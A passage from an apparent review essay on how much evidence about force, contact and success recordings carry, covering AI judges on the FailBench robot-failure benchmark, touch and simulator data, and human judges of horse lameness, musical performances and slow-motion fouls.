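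Bao and colleagues point out that this kind of correlation is low when the things being rated differ little. Average ratings of the power grips ranged only from 3.3 to 5.0, yet the instruments measured grip forces from 5 to 18 kilograms. Some of this mismatch could be legitimate, because the scale is relative to a person's maximum and the workers may have differed in strength. Still, the mismatch is what one would expect if the raters could see that a hand was gripping a tool but not how tightly.

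### Surgeons who can't feel the tissue

Surgeons who operate through a robot often feel little or nothing of the tissue and must judge from the screen how hard they are pulling. *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* (Trute, Alijani and Erden, 2024) reviews the signs they can use. Tissue stretches, and a bowel can turn a lighter red where an instrument has cut off its blood flow. When a surgeon pulls wet tissue tight, the round reflections on it become a sharp white line along its edge.

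Trute and colleagues suggest that surgeons can judge a sideways pull more easily than a squeeze, because a squeeze may not move the tissue in any particular direction. The instrument also covers the point of contact, where the most useful evidence would be. Both explanations are hypotheses drawn from the literature, but they are consistent with the ergonomists' difficulty judging grips.

Experience seems to help people recognize visible signs of force and contact. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* describes a test in which 25 surgeons examined specially made membranes without being able to feel them. Of the expert surgeons, 67% identified which quarter of a membrane contained a metal clip, compared with 37% of the others and 25% expected from guessing. Many of the less experienced surgeons missed visible evidence of the clip, so part of their error came from judgment rather than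 missing information.

Visible signs of force may not be enough for a person to control it well. In one exercise, novices used a surgical robot to draw a circle while pressing as lightly as possible. *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces* notes that the pencil's shadow showed when it touched the paper, and that the pad moved visibly under pressure. Even so, their median peak force was 6.43 newtons, compared with 3.57 when the controls vibrated in response to force, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. The novices could also press a little and watch the result, which someone judging a recording cannot do.

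### Software that estimates touch

Software can extract evidence of force that a viewer might miss. One method tracks the small movements that breathing and the heartbeat cause in an organ. These movements help show how the organ responds to force, which a single picture of a dent does not. The method uses them to model how the organ deforms, then estimates the force of an instrument pressing on it.

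Without such a model, similar-looking dents can mean different forces. If a surface behaves like a simple spring, a material twice as stiff takes twice the force to dent to the same depth. *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning with Vision* (2020) compared neural networks that estimated force from camera images, from data on the robot's own state, or from both. The network with both inputs was the most accurate with an unfamiliar tool, but the network with only robot data did best with an unfamiliar material. The network with only images was also sensitive to changes in camera angle.

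How well force can be estimated from video also depends on the kind of contact. The survey *Force Sensing in Robot-assisted Keyhole Endoscopy* (2021) reports that software can estimate pushing forces more easily than pulling forces, because pushing deforms tissue smoothly while grasping and pulling deform it irregularly. It adds that a camera at the usual 30 frames per second allows at most 30 estimates per second, too few to follow the force of a sharp tap.

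More recently, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *FELT*, trained a model to predict a map of pressure on each of a robot gripper's two fingers, given only an image from a camera on the robot's wrist. They trained it on 2.6 million pairs of camera images and readings from pressure sensors on the fingers. On new objects and tasks, the model correctly predicted whether a finger was in contact 81.6% of the time. Across four tasks, estimates of how hard the contact was had average errors 31% to 82% larger when based on the model's internal features than when based on real sensor readings.

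Li and colleagues then gave these features to policies that controlled a real robot arm. In 40 trials of each task, success at inserting a test tube rose from 35% to 55%, and success at inserting a triangular peg rose from 60% to 82.5%. As with the cropped videos that helped Gemini 3 Flash, the gain must have come from using the same images better, with the help of what the model had learned from earlier touch data. Some of the vision-only policies' failures, like a judge's shortfall, therefore came from not fully using the evidence in the images. Li and colleagues did not test human viewers, so the result doesn't show how much of this evidence a person could see.

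Training can't make every contact visible. Li and colleagues warn that their method can fail when the view is heavily obstructed, and that images can't reveal properties of a contact that leave no visual trace.

### Forces that cancel

A force is easiest to judge from video when it speeds something up, bends it, dents it or upsets someone's balance, and hardest when an equal and opposite force cancels it and the objects are too stiff to deform visibly.

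A steady grip is the most familiar example. Suppose two fingers hold a mug from opposite sides, each pressing with force $N$. The two presses cancel, and friction supports the mug's weight as long as

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram mug and a coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. A grip of 3 newtons and a grip of 15 newtons hold the mug equally still, but a slight jolt could make it slip from the weaker one. With a paper cup, the stronger grip might show as a buckled side. With a ceramic mug, the best evidence may be a flattened or pale fingertip, and a gripper with hard pads lacks even that.

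This matters only if the judge has to say how secure the grip was, since anyone can see whether the mug rose.

Preload, the force with which fastened parts press together before any outside load acts on them, is also hard to see. Once a screw's head rests against the surface, turning it further mostly stretches the screw and squeezes the parts. Suppose a screw in a metal joint advances 1 millimeter per turn, and each millimeter of combined stretch and squeeze takes 50,000 newtons. Turning the screw another 10 degrees adds less than 0.03 millimeters of stretch and squeeze but about 1,400 newtons of preload.

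A viewer with a close, clear view could try to count how many degrees the screw turns after its head touches the surface. The torque would still be uncertain, because much of it goes into overcoming friction, which varies with the threads and any oil on them. If a motorized screwdriver on a rigid arm turns the screw, the viewer can't even look for strain in a person's wrist as a hint.

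## How much do extra views, touch sensors and simulator state improve a judge?

A channel ablation adds or removes a camera or sensor and measures how the judge's errors change, which helps show what a recording lacks. Automatic judges suit this experiment well because a model can judge thousands of episodes, then judge them again with one input missing, without its first answers affecting the second set.

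The benchmark *FailBench*, from September 2026, tests such judges on ordinary recordings. The recordings come from 14 sources, 12 with real robots and two with simulated ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got about one verdict in four wrong. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, such as fitting a plug into a socket, no model scored above 0.60, and the average over all 13 models was 0.52, close to guessing. The models saw each of these attempts from three cameras, including one on the robot's wrist.

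Elsewhere in the benchmark, the models did not score higher on sources with more views either. Their balanced accuracy averaged 0.64 on the seven sources with one view, 0.60 on the three with two views and 0.59 on the three with three. The fourteenth source contains only failures, so it has no balanced accuracy. The extra cameras may not explain the lower scores, because the sources also differ in their tasks, robots and picture quality. Navasardyan and colleagues did not run a channel ablation, which would have shown the models the same assembly attempts with and without the wrist camera.

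The kind of evidence seems to have mattered more than the number of cameras. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through the errors and found that the models usually noticed a robot picking up the wrong object, but usually missed jaws that closed on nothing or a grasp that slipped. This is an impression, since they did not label the episodes by type of failure, but the scores are consistent with it. One model reached 0.95 on a source in which the person driving the arm made mistakes on purpose. About three quarters of the benchmark's failures were unintentional, and these can be much harder to see, such as a peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole.

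Some of the differences did not come from the recordings. Five of the 13 models were specially trained to detect robot failures, and none of the five beat the general model it started from overall. One of them, Guardian, scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two sources its developers had published, compared with 0.56 and 0.58 for its starting model. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its starting model 0.64. Both models had the same recordings, so the special training must explain both the gain and the loss.

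A better model than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025, could raise all of these scores without any change to the cameras.

### Evidence the models overlooked

Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome helped Gemini 3 Flash on average, but the gain was uneven. On one simulated source accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80, while on a source of bin-to-bin picking it fell from 0.92 to 0.87. On the assembly attempts it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. (These runs used settings that reduce randomness, so the starting scores differ a little from those in the main test.)

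A second experiment helps explain why cropping works. With Gemma-4-31B-it as the judge, cropping raised the average from 0.768 to 0.787, and blacking out everything outside the box raised it to 0.784. The blackout leaves the important object at its original size, so most of the gain probably came from removing distractions. Enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame reduced the average to 0.774, which erased most of the gain.

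On the assembly attempts, the blackout raised Gemma's score from 0.61 to 0.65. That is only five or six more of the 124 attempts, so the gain could be due to chance. Still, sampling error aside, an ideal judge would score at least 0.65 on the original videos, because the blackout only removes information from them. A majority vote of the three strongest models raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.78 but scored only 0.55 on assembly.

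Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, mostly Gemma's, and noticed a bias toward "success". Gemma's reasoning often raised the right doubt without following it up. In one episode, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but ended in a verdict of success without answering it. In another, the gripper dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

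This reading covered a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, and Navasardyan and colleagues make no statistical claim for it. A result from the main test also suggests that Gemini 3 Flash leans toward answering "success". It recognized only 12 of 30 scripted kitchen failures, while Gemma recognized 22. Other models had the opposite bias, including the two that answered "failure" to almost everything. Because the bias changes from model to model on the same recordings, it counts as part of the judges' shortfall. Slightly more than half of the attempts were failures, so an ideal judge would have had no reason to settle its doubts in favor of success.

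Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before its wrong answers and 1,464 before its right ones. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort does not remove the bias. But hard episodes could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning on the same episodes.

### Combining several cameras

An extra view helps a judge only if the judge can combine it with the other views. Gemma could not do this when the grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera but the other two showed them on the table.

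*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill with 1,708 questions about robot scenes photographed from several positions. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%. People scored 91%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 56%. On questions that required finding the same object in two views, people scored 95% and GPT-5 scored 29%. The people and the models had the same pictures, so about 35 or more of GPT-5's 44 percentage points of error were shortfall, not channel loss.

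That share would not hold for every set of recordings. Feng and colleagues avoided ambiguous questions, which keeps the human score high, and they tested models from 2025 and earlier.

GPT-4 Turbo, given only the text of the questions, chose the right plan of action 42% of the time, while GPT-4o, which was also given the pictures, did so 33% of the time. Some of the right answers must have been guessable from the wording. A channel ablation should therefore include a run with no recording. Otherwise, we may credit a camera with information that came from the question.

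Zoppellari, Becattini and colleagues (2026) test extra cameras more directly in *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities*. They trained models to estimate what percentage of a task a two-armed robot had completed. The robot had one camera on its head and one on each arm, and its six tasks included washing a pan and pushing a chair. The average error was 6.2 percentage points with the head camera alone and 4.9 with all three cameras. The left-arm camera alone gave an error of 10.0, the same as a baseline that ignored the images and counted frames.

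Pushing a chair is an exception to Zoppellari and colleagues' claim that three cameras did best on every task. In their results, the error for that task was 5.4 points with the head camera alone and 6.3 with all three. An ideal judge could have ignored the arm cameras, so the higher error comes from the model and its training.

The apparent value of the extra cameras also depended on the training method. In one test, the models saw only the last quarter of each task, as a separate video. Models trained on whole videos had an error of 28 points with only the head camera and 7 with all three, a gap of more than 20 points. Zoppellari and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on random segments of the videos, so that it could not rely on counting frames. The errors fell to 6.4 and 4.8, a gap of less than 2 points, which suggests that the large single-camera error in the first comparison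 came mostly from the training method.

These figures concern progress, not success. Zoppellari and colleagues define progress as the share of the task's duration that has passed. A model could therefore estimate progress perfectly even when the robot washes the pan badly.

### Touch and grasping

*The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017) compared sight and touch on the same grasps. The robot attempted 9,269 grasps on 106 objects. Each of its two fingertips had a GelSight sensor, a soft pad with a small camera behind it that photographs how the pad deforms against an object. In every trial, the gripper closed on the object with a randomly chosen force, tried to lift it and waited two seconds.

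Neural networks then predicted whether the object would still be in the gripper after those two seconds. They received images from before the grasp and from when the fingers had closed but not yet lifted the object. The table shows their accuracy on objects not used in training.

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 61.8% |
| Color camera | 68.8% |
| Color camera and gripper position | 68.8% |
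| Depth camera | 73.2% |
| Amount of indentation in each pad | 72.7% |
| Touch images, left finger only | 75.3% |
| Touch images, right finger only | 73.8% |
| Touch images, both fingers | 75.6% |
| Color camera and touch images | 77.8% |

Adding touch to the color camera gained 9 points, while adding the color camera to touch gained about 2. How much a sensor adds depends on what the judge already has, because the information from the two sensors overlaps. For instance, both contain some evidence of where the fingers are on the object.

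The depth camera, which filmed from the same position as the color camera, closed nearly two thirds of the gap between color and touch. The color-camera network therefore lacked some geometry that can be measured without a touch sensor. A better network may have been able to recover some of that geometry from the color images.

The indentation row uses only two numbers, one for each pad, which reflect how hard and over how large an area the object pressed. They predicted the outcome better than the color images did. This makes sense because Calandra and colleagues deliberately varied the gripping force from firm to too gentle, and a picture of closed fingers shows little of that force. Touch might have added less if every grasp had used the same force.

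The study is only indirect evidence about judging recordings, because the networks had to predict the outcome before the lift. A judge of the finished episode can see whether the object leaves the table and stays up, often from ordinary camera footage. A prediction can also fail for reasons no sensor could have measured when the fingers closed, such as a disturbance during the lift.

The labels may also have favored touch. Most came from a classifier that used touch images taken after the lift, and people labeled only a small set of borderline or visibly wrong cases. If a worn pad made the classifier mistake an empty gripper for a full one, the networks with touch, which had earlier images from the same pad, could learn to repeat the mistake, and the test would count their wrong answers as right. Calandra and colleagues did not report the classifier's error rate, so the size of any such advantage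 is unknown.

### Force and sound in assembly

The assembly attempts on which the *FailBench* models did so badly come from *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025), a dataset recorded with many more sensors than those models had access to. It contains 4,551 demonstrations, 4,035 of them successful, of a robot arm picking up, inserting, removing and placing 17 objects from a standard test board, including pegs, gears and electrical plugs. The equipment included three ordinary cameras, three microphones and a force and torque sensor at the wrist.

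It also included an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. In one demonstration, a peg got stuck on its way into a hole and the robot nudged it. The event camera's data clearly show the peg's movement.

The operator steered the arm with a device that let them feel the contact forces. Sliwowski and colleagues note that these forces helped the operator tell whether a peg had lined up with its hole. The models in *FailBench* never received this evidence of success.

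This leaves the cause of the hardest errors unclear. The cameras may not have captured whether a plug was fully in its socket. The models may have missed a visible gap of a millimeter or two, or they may not have known what a properly inserted part looks like on this particular board, one explanation Navasardyan and colleagues suggest. The obvious next step is to give the judge the force and sound recordings that some sources include. A clear rise in accuracy would show that the recordings help, but if accuracy stayed the same, that could be because the models do not know how to read a force trace.

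*M2R2* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) reports a channel ablation on the REASSEMBLE data, but for a different question. Its models had to identify each action the robot performed, the object involved, and when the action began and ended. In the table, the naming score counts an action as correct if its label is right and its predicted time span overlaps sufficiently with the true one. The timing score counts the transitions between actions that a model placed within 10 frames of the right moment. Both scores have a maximum of 100 and penalize false detections.

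| Information | Naming score | Timing score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.6 | 44.3 |
| Sound only | 36.4 | 80.1 |
| Robot's own sensors only | 74.5 | 80.3 |
| Everything | 74.6 | 82.4 |
| Everything except force and torque | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| Everything except hand position and speed | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Everything except gripper width | 64.2 | 82.2 |

Sound was nearly as good as the robot's own sensors for timing, probably because plugs click and grippers make a noise when they move. It was much worse for naming, since many parts sound alike.

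The robot's own sensors did almost as well alone as with the cameras and microphone added. Gripper width contributed more to this than force and torque did, since removing it lowered the naming score by about 10 points, compared with about 5 for force and torque. The parts on the board differ in size, so the distance between the gripper's fingers often identifies the part. Sliwowski and Lee point out that the cameras would matter more for objects of the same width, such as a bottle of orange juice and a bottle of water.

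The low score for the cameras is partly a result of the software. When Sliwowski and Lee used an earlier method to extract features from the video and kept the later stage of the system the same, the naming score with video alone was 5.1 instead of 21.6. Since changing the software alone made a fourfold difference, neither number is a reliable measure of what the cameras captured. Visibility probably matters too, because the earlier method scored between 64 and 74 with video alone on a robot bartending dataset, where the objects are easier to see.

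None of this settles whether force data would help a judge decide whether a plug is fully in its socket. A model can recognize that the robot is inserting a USB plug without knowing whether the insertion worked.

### When the labels come from a sensor

More recently, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoTacWAM*, trained a model to detect whether a robot's fingertips were touching the object it was handling. The data came from four tasks: wiping a whiteboard, inserting a plug, moving tofu and pouring water. The model was right 92.65% of the time with a wrist camera and 99.91% of the time with the touch sensors. A guess based only on how common contact was in the training data was right 81.37% of the time.

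The comparison favors the model with touch data because the labels came from the touch sensors. Software marked a moment as contact when the sensor readings passed fixed thresholds for a few frames in a row. The model with touch data had to learn little more than those thresholds, so its near-perfect score reflects how the labels were made more than how useful touch is. Jin and colleagues also left out moments when the readings were ambiguous, such as when a closed gripper registered only a weak response. For some of those moments, camera footage might have been more informative than touch data.

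The figure for the camera is more informative because it shows that close-up images contained a good deal of evidence about contact, at least for tasks like those in training. The images contained less evidence about how strong the contact was. When the model classified the strength as none, light, medium or high, it was right 79% of the time from the camera and 93% from touch. The camera result also depended partly on touch, because Jin and colleagues used the touch-based predictions to train the part of the model that read the images.

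Adding the camera to the touch sensors slightly lowered the model's accuracy, from 99.91% to 99.06% on contact and from 93.25% to 91.37% on strength. As with the extra cameras in the chair task, the whole loss is shortfall. Jin and colleagues had good reason to accept the lower accuracy, because they built the model to control a robot that might lose a camera or a sensor partway through a task.

### What simulator state supplies

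A record of a simulated episode can contain all the physical information, because the simulator calculates the position and speed of every object at every step, along with the contacts and forces between them. Anyone who saves these numbers can also recreate any moment and view it from any angle, including from behind a hand that blocked the original view. Running the simulator again from the start produces new episodes instead of recreating the saved one.

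In *DexDuet*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took saved hand and object positions from other groups' simulated runs, loaded them into their own simulator frame by frame, and measured where the hands touched the objects.

However, simulators differ in how much of their state they make available. Isaac Gym, one of the simulators Zhang and colleagues used, reports only the net force on each body when it runs on a graphics processor. The net force on a finger squeezed equally from both sides is zero, the same as if nothing touched it. Zhang and colleagues had to infer which part a finger was pressing by checking which surface lay within 1.5 centimeters of it.

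The state is also only as realistic as the simulator's settings. In the Isaac Gym scene, which Zhang and colleagues reused from an earlier project, the robot hands have a friction coefficient of 4.0, far higher than most pairs of real materials have. The contact forces are exact for the simulated episode, but a real hand with ordinary friction might drop the same object.

Zhang and colleagues wanted pairs of simulated robot hands to copy how a person handles an object, such as opening a ketchup bottle. The usual test is whether the object follows the same path as in the person's demonstration. A robot can pass it while its fingers slide around or while it holds the wrong part, so Zhang and colleagues added a measure of contact. It works as follows:

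1. Find every short stretch of the demonstration, six frames long, in which one of the person's hands holds a part of the object without sliding more than a centimeter.
2. At the same point in the robot's episode, find the places where the matching robot hand touches that part.
3. Measure how far those places move across the part by the end of the stretch.
4. Give a high score for little movement and a score of zero if the hand is not touching the part or the robot has lost the object.

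They compared 122 pairs of runs in which their method and an earlier one had moved the object almost equally well. Their method had the better contact score in 117 of them. Judging by the object's path alone would have hidden this difference.

Eleven raters then watched 24 videos to test whether people would notice the differences in contact that the score measures. Each video showed the human demonstration above two robot episodes, and raters answered the question "Which robot handles the object the way the human does?" They chose the episode with the higher contact score in 251 of 264 judgments (95.1%), and a majority chose it in every video.

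This is good evidence that the measure tracks something people can see, but it doesn't show that simulator state beats video, because the raters reached the same verdicts from video alone. Zhang and colleagues also limited the study to pairs whose contact scores differed by at least 10 points out of 100, and smaller differences may be harder to see. To show an advantage for simulator state, a study would need episodes that people misjudge from video but that can be judged correctly from the contact data.

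The measure also ignores most of what the simulator calculates. It uses distances and movement but not force, so a gentle grip and a crushing one get the same score if neither slides. For most of the robot hands, a point counts as touching if it is within 1.5 centimeters of the surface.

Saved simulator state describes a grip completely but does not define good handling. Zhang and colleagues chose resemblance to the person in the demonstration as their standard and told the raters to use it. If that person held the bottle awkwardly, a robot with the same grip would score higher than one with a safer grip.

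Even a success verdict depends on a rule that someone chose. For the two simulated sources in *FailBench*, a program judged each attempt by checking the final state against a goal its programmers had written. The best scores on these sources, from models that watched a single view, were 0.83 and 0.79. Mislabeled episodes are less likely to explain the errors here than on real recordings, because the program applies its rule the same way every time. But if the program counts a drawer as closed when it is within a centimeter of the frame, and a model calls it open because the gap is visible in the video, the benchmark records an error even though both have the drawer's position right.

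## When does more information fail to help a human judge?

Even when a recording contains all the evidence needed for a verdict, people can miss it or give it the wrong weight, as automatic judges sometimes do. More information may then not improve their verdicts, and may make them worse. Research on lame horses shows this well, because researchers can check what vets say they see against motion sensor data.

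Keegan and colleagues (2010), in *Repeatability of subjective evaluation of lameness in horses*, had two to five clinicians examine each of 131 horses in person. After watching a horse trot in a straight line, the clinicians agreed on whether a limb was lame 76.6% of the time. After a full examination, which could include bending the horse's joints and watching it trot in circles, they agreed 72.9% of the time. Kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.45.

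If the full examination had corrected many mistakes, the clinicians would probably have agreed more often. Their agreement depended much more on how lame the horse was, at 93.1% for clear lameness and 61.9% for mild lameness.

### Lame horses on video

Hammarberg, Egenvall and colleagues (2015), in *Rater agreement of visual lameness assessment in horses during lungeing*, showed 86 vets 20-second videos of horses trotting in a circle on a long line. The vets could replay each video as often as they liked before they chose the leg they would examine first or judged the horse sound (not lame). Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.38 among experienced vets and 0.25 among the rest.

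Researchers knew the right answer for eight of the videos because they had made the horse temporarily lame by tightening a screw against the sole of one hoof. Depending on the video, between 72% and 88% of the vets chose the correct leg when it was a front leg, and between 22% and 69% did when it was a hind leg. In two videos of a horse with a lame left hind leg, about two thirds of the vets chose the left front leg.

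A horse with a sore hind leg also changes how it moves the rest of its body, which may explain that mistake. Vets detect front-leg lameness mainly from the head, which simply moves up and down, and hind-leg lameness from the pelvis, which rises, falls and rotates at once. The vets may have noticed a conspicuous head movement that was only a side effect of the sore hind leg.

Some of the other errors could be channel loss. The sensor system counted a 3-millimeter difference in pelvic movement as abnormal. The camera had to capture a circle 8 to 10 meters wide, so even if the image was 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covered at least 4 millimeters. Software might recover such a small difference by averaging over many strides, but a viewer might be unable to see it.

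The vets' inconsistency is better evidence that they fell short of an ideal judge. Hammarberg and colleagues included ten videos twice, and the median kappa between a vet's first and second answers was 0.57. An ideal judge would have no reason to change the verdict, because a repeated video contains the same evidence.

Researchers can set exactly how uneven the movement in an animation is, which largely removes doubts about the camera. Parkes and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of the development of 'domain-restricted' expertise*, showed 12 clinicians and 24 veterinary students two moving markers that represented the two sides of a horse's pelvis. People noticed a difference between the markers' movements only when it reached about 25%. If one side rose 8 centimeters, the other would have to rise about 6 or 10.

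The clinicians were no better than the students when the markers followed an artificial wave, but they did better when the markers followed data from real lame horses. Their experience had apparently taught them what lameness looks like without making them more sensitive to uneven movement in general.

Starke and Oosterlinck (2019), in *Reliability of equine visual lameness classification as a function of expertise*, showed realistic animations of horses to people at a veterinary seminar and asked them to judge lameness. The participants correctly called a sound horse sound 72% of the time when judging its front legs, but only 28% of the time when judging its hind legs. Years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy. Difficulty seeing small differences can't fully explain these results, because a viewer who saw no difference could have answered "sound". The participants may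 have expected to find lame horses. *Objective Assessment of Equine Locomotor Symmetry Using an Inertial Sensor System* (2024) lists expectation among the main causes of disagreement between vets, along with the limited resolution of the eye.

Some groups of vets do better. In *Visual lameness assessment in comparison to quantitative gait analysis data* (Hardeman and colleagues, 2021), clinicians with at least eight years' experience judged 23 cases both in person and on video, and they agreed well about which leg was lame. According to American Farriers Journal's *Researchers Study Equine Lameness Evaluation Methods*, the team attributed this partly to the clinicians having worked together. Colleagues may agree because they have learned to look for the right signs or because they have learned to make the same mistakes.

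### Silent videos of musicians

Researchers can test directly whether adding sound or video makes people worse at judging musical performances by giving some people only the video, some only the sound, and some both. Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) used six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten classical competitions and asked people to pick the winner. Most people expect the sound to matter most, and when Tsay paid for correct guesses and let people choose their recordings, 58.5% chose sound alone. However, people guessed best from silent video.

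The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Tsay's experiments and in two later studies. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) first reused nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and then tried new ones (*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*). Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) used clips of violinists playing the same passage, filmed from similar angles (*When eyes outvote ears*).

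| Experiment | Guessing | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, people with little experience of classical music | 33.3 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 35.4 |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 33.3 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 29.5 |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33.3 | 38.7 | 29.7 | 36.4 |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner or runner-up | 50.0 | 51.1 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner or someone eliminated earlier | 50.0 | 45.2 | 68.4 | 63.6 |
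| Vogt and colleagues | 33.3 | 50.5 | 35.1 | 38.0 |

In every row, people with both picture and sound did worse than people with only the more useful of the two. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. But in Tsay's first experiment, people with both were right 11 percentage points less often than people with the silent video. Apart from sampling error, that whole gap is shortfall, because the people with both could have ignored the sound and judged from the picture alone.

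When Mehr and colleagues paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds, people did much better with sound, so the results don't show that sight is generally a better guide to musical quality. A large difference in playing may be audible within six seconds, while two finalists may both sound excellent.

In *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation with 155 people, using competitions for piano and for the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed instrument. For both instruments, judgments from sound improved relative to judgments from silent video as the gap in ability between performers grew. Silent video was clearly better only for closely matched pianists, while sound was clearly better only for shamisen players of unequal rank. Chiba and colleagues also reanalyzed the experiment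 with winners and runners-up, which Mehr and colleagues had counted as a failure to replicate Tsay because people did no better than chance with silent video. The reanalysis showed that people still did significantly better with silent video than with sound alone.

A correct answer here means the jury's choice, which isn't an independent measure of how well someone played. If a violinist's confident manner impressed the jury, it could help viewers guess the winner even if it added nothing to the music. That doesn't explain the lower scores when people had both sources, since the task was to guess the jury's choice in every condition.

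The number of clips limits the findings more than the number of people does. Mehr and colleagues point out that Tsay's clips vary in camera angle, how much of the audience they show, and other features that could give the winner away. Vogt and colleagues controlled the camera and the music, but their 104 participants judged only four competitions, so one visually striking winner could raise the silent-video score considerably.

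### Slow motion and intent

People often judge an act differently when they see it in slow motion, though an ideal judge who knew the playback speed would reach the same verdict at either speed. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants, using surveillance footage of a murder and broadcasts of violent contact in American football. Viewers who saw an act in slow motion thought it more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had more time to act. In the murder case, the odds of a unanimous first-degree murder verdict were four times higher for juries that had seen only the slow version.

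Telling viewers how much time really passed did not remove slow motion's effect on their judgments, according to *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, a summary of the research by the business school Chicago Booth. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues found that showing viewers both regular speed and slow motion reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

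Referees might resist this effect because they know the game far better than these viewers did. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 88 elite soccer referees 60 tackles, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. The referees chose no card, a yellow card or a red card. Their decisions matched those of an expert panel 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, which was not a significant difference.

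Slow motion did make the referees harsher. It raised the odds of a more severe decision by a factor of $e^{0.90}$, or about 2.5. In the published model, when the panel thought a typical tackle deserved a yellow card, a typical referee's chance of showing a red rises from about 6% at normal speed to 13% in slow motion. When the panel thought the tackle deserved a red, that chance rises from about 41% to 63%. Slow motion therefore led to more unjustified red cards and more justified ones, which helps explain why the referees became harsher without becoming noticeably more or less accurate.

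This makes it hard to say that slow motion harmed their judgment overall. The panel could watch at both speeds, and slow motion may have partly shaped its standard.

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no general bias toward harshness from slow motion. The 80 elite English officials called an act deliberate in 53.8% of judgments after slow motion and 56.3% after normal speed, not a significant difference. In slow motion, they judged yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, which made the two easier to tell apart.

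Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so their slow-motion clips showed only the second and a half around the contact and left out most of the build-up. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds. Their experiment is therefore the better test of speed alone, although Mather and Breivik's is closer to what a video referee actually watches.

Slow motion may also make a blow look softer, even as it makes a deliberate act look more deliberate. *Slow motion in films and video clips* describes how the 1991 footage of police officers beating the motorist Rodney King looked less harmful to jurors in slow motion, and how King seemed to play a more active part.

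Slow motion is more clearly useful for judging position and timing. Spitz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it helped officials judge offside and helped referees spot fouls at corner kicks, where several players may be pushing one another at once. Soccer's rules roughly follow this division. Video referees are supposed to use slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of an offense or decide on handball.

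### Confidence is a poor guide

Starke and Oosterlinck found no association between confidence and accuracy. Tsay's participants bet on the kind of recording that helped them least.

In *Evaluation of feedback methods for improved detection of hindlimb lameness in horses*, Leclercq, Byström and colleagues (2022) found that people can also misjudge whether they are improving. They gave 64 riding instructors and trainers two weeks of practice at spotting hind-leg lameness on video. After each practice video, one group saw the answer and watched again at full speed. A second group also watched at 65% of full speed. A third group also had the slow-motion replay, plus a narrator's explanations and a 15-minute film about which parts of the horse to watch.

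The table shows results at normal speed for the ten test videos that had not appeared in the practice sessions. Guessing would give 33%.

| Practice | Correct before | Correct after | Rated the training good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 49% | 48% | 14% |
| Full speed and slow motion | 43% | 57% | 28% |
| Slow motion, narration and film | 50% | 48% | 86% |

The group with the most information liked the training most but did not improve. Leclercq and colleagues suggest that the narration overloaded or distracted people. This is plausible but uncertain, because 15 of the 23 people in that group accidentally started practicing before the first test, which may have raised their starting score. Only the slow-motion group improved significantly on new videos, but its final score was not significantly higher than the other groups'.

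Participants' self-assessments were somewhat informative in this study. Before the training, those who claimed no ability averaged 4.8 correct answers out of 13, while those who called their ability advanced averaged 7.6 and so still got about four in ten wrong.

### Better displays and better judges

Showing the evidence more slowly, larger or with less clutter mainly helps people who would otherwise overlook it. This helps less when people notice the evidence but misinterpret it.

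Removing irrelevant movement seems to help people judge lameness. In *Effect of gamified perceptual learning on visual detection and discrimination skills* (Starke, Miles and colleagues, 2021), 36 veterinary students learned to spot lameness in animated horses by playing a game that became harder as they improved. In one part, the pelvis only moved up and down, and more than 80% of the students could reliably identify the lame hind leg when the unevenness was 40% or more. In the next part, the pelvis also rotated, but equally on both sides, so the rotation gave no clue to the lame leg. The students then needed 50% unevenness, despite the extra practice.

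Tsay's experiments also included clips reduced to moving outlines. People picked the winner from these 48.8% of the time, about as often as from ordinary silent video, so removing most of the picture made little difference to their accuracy.

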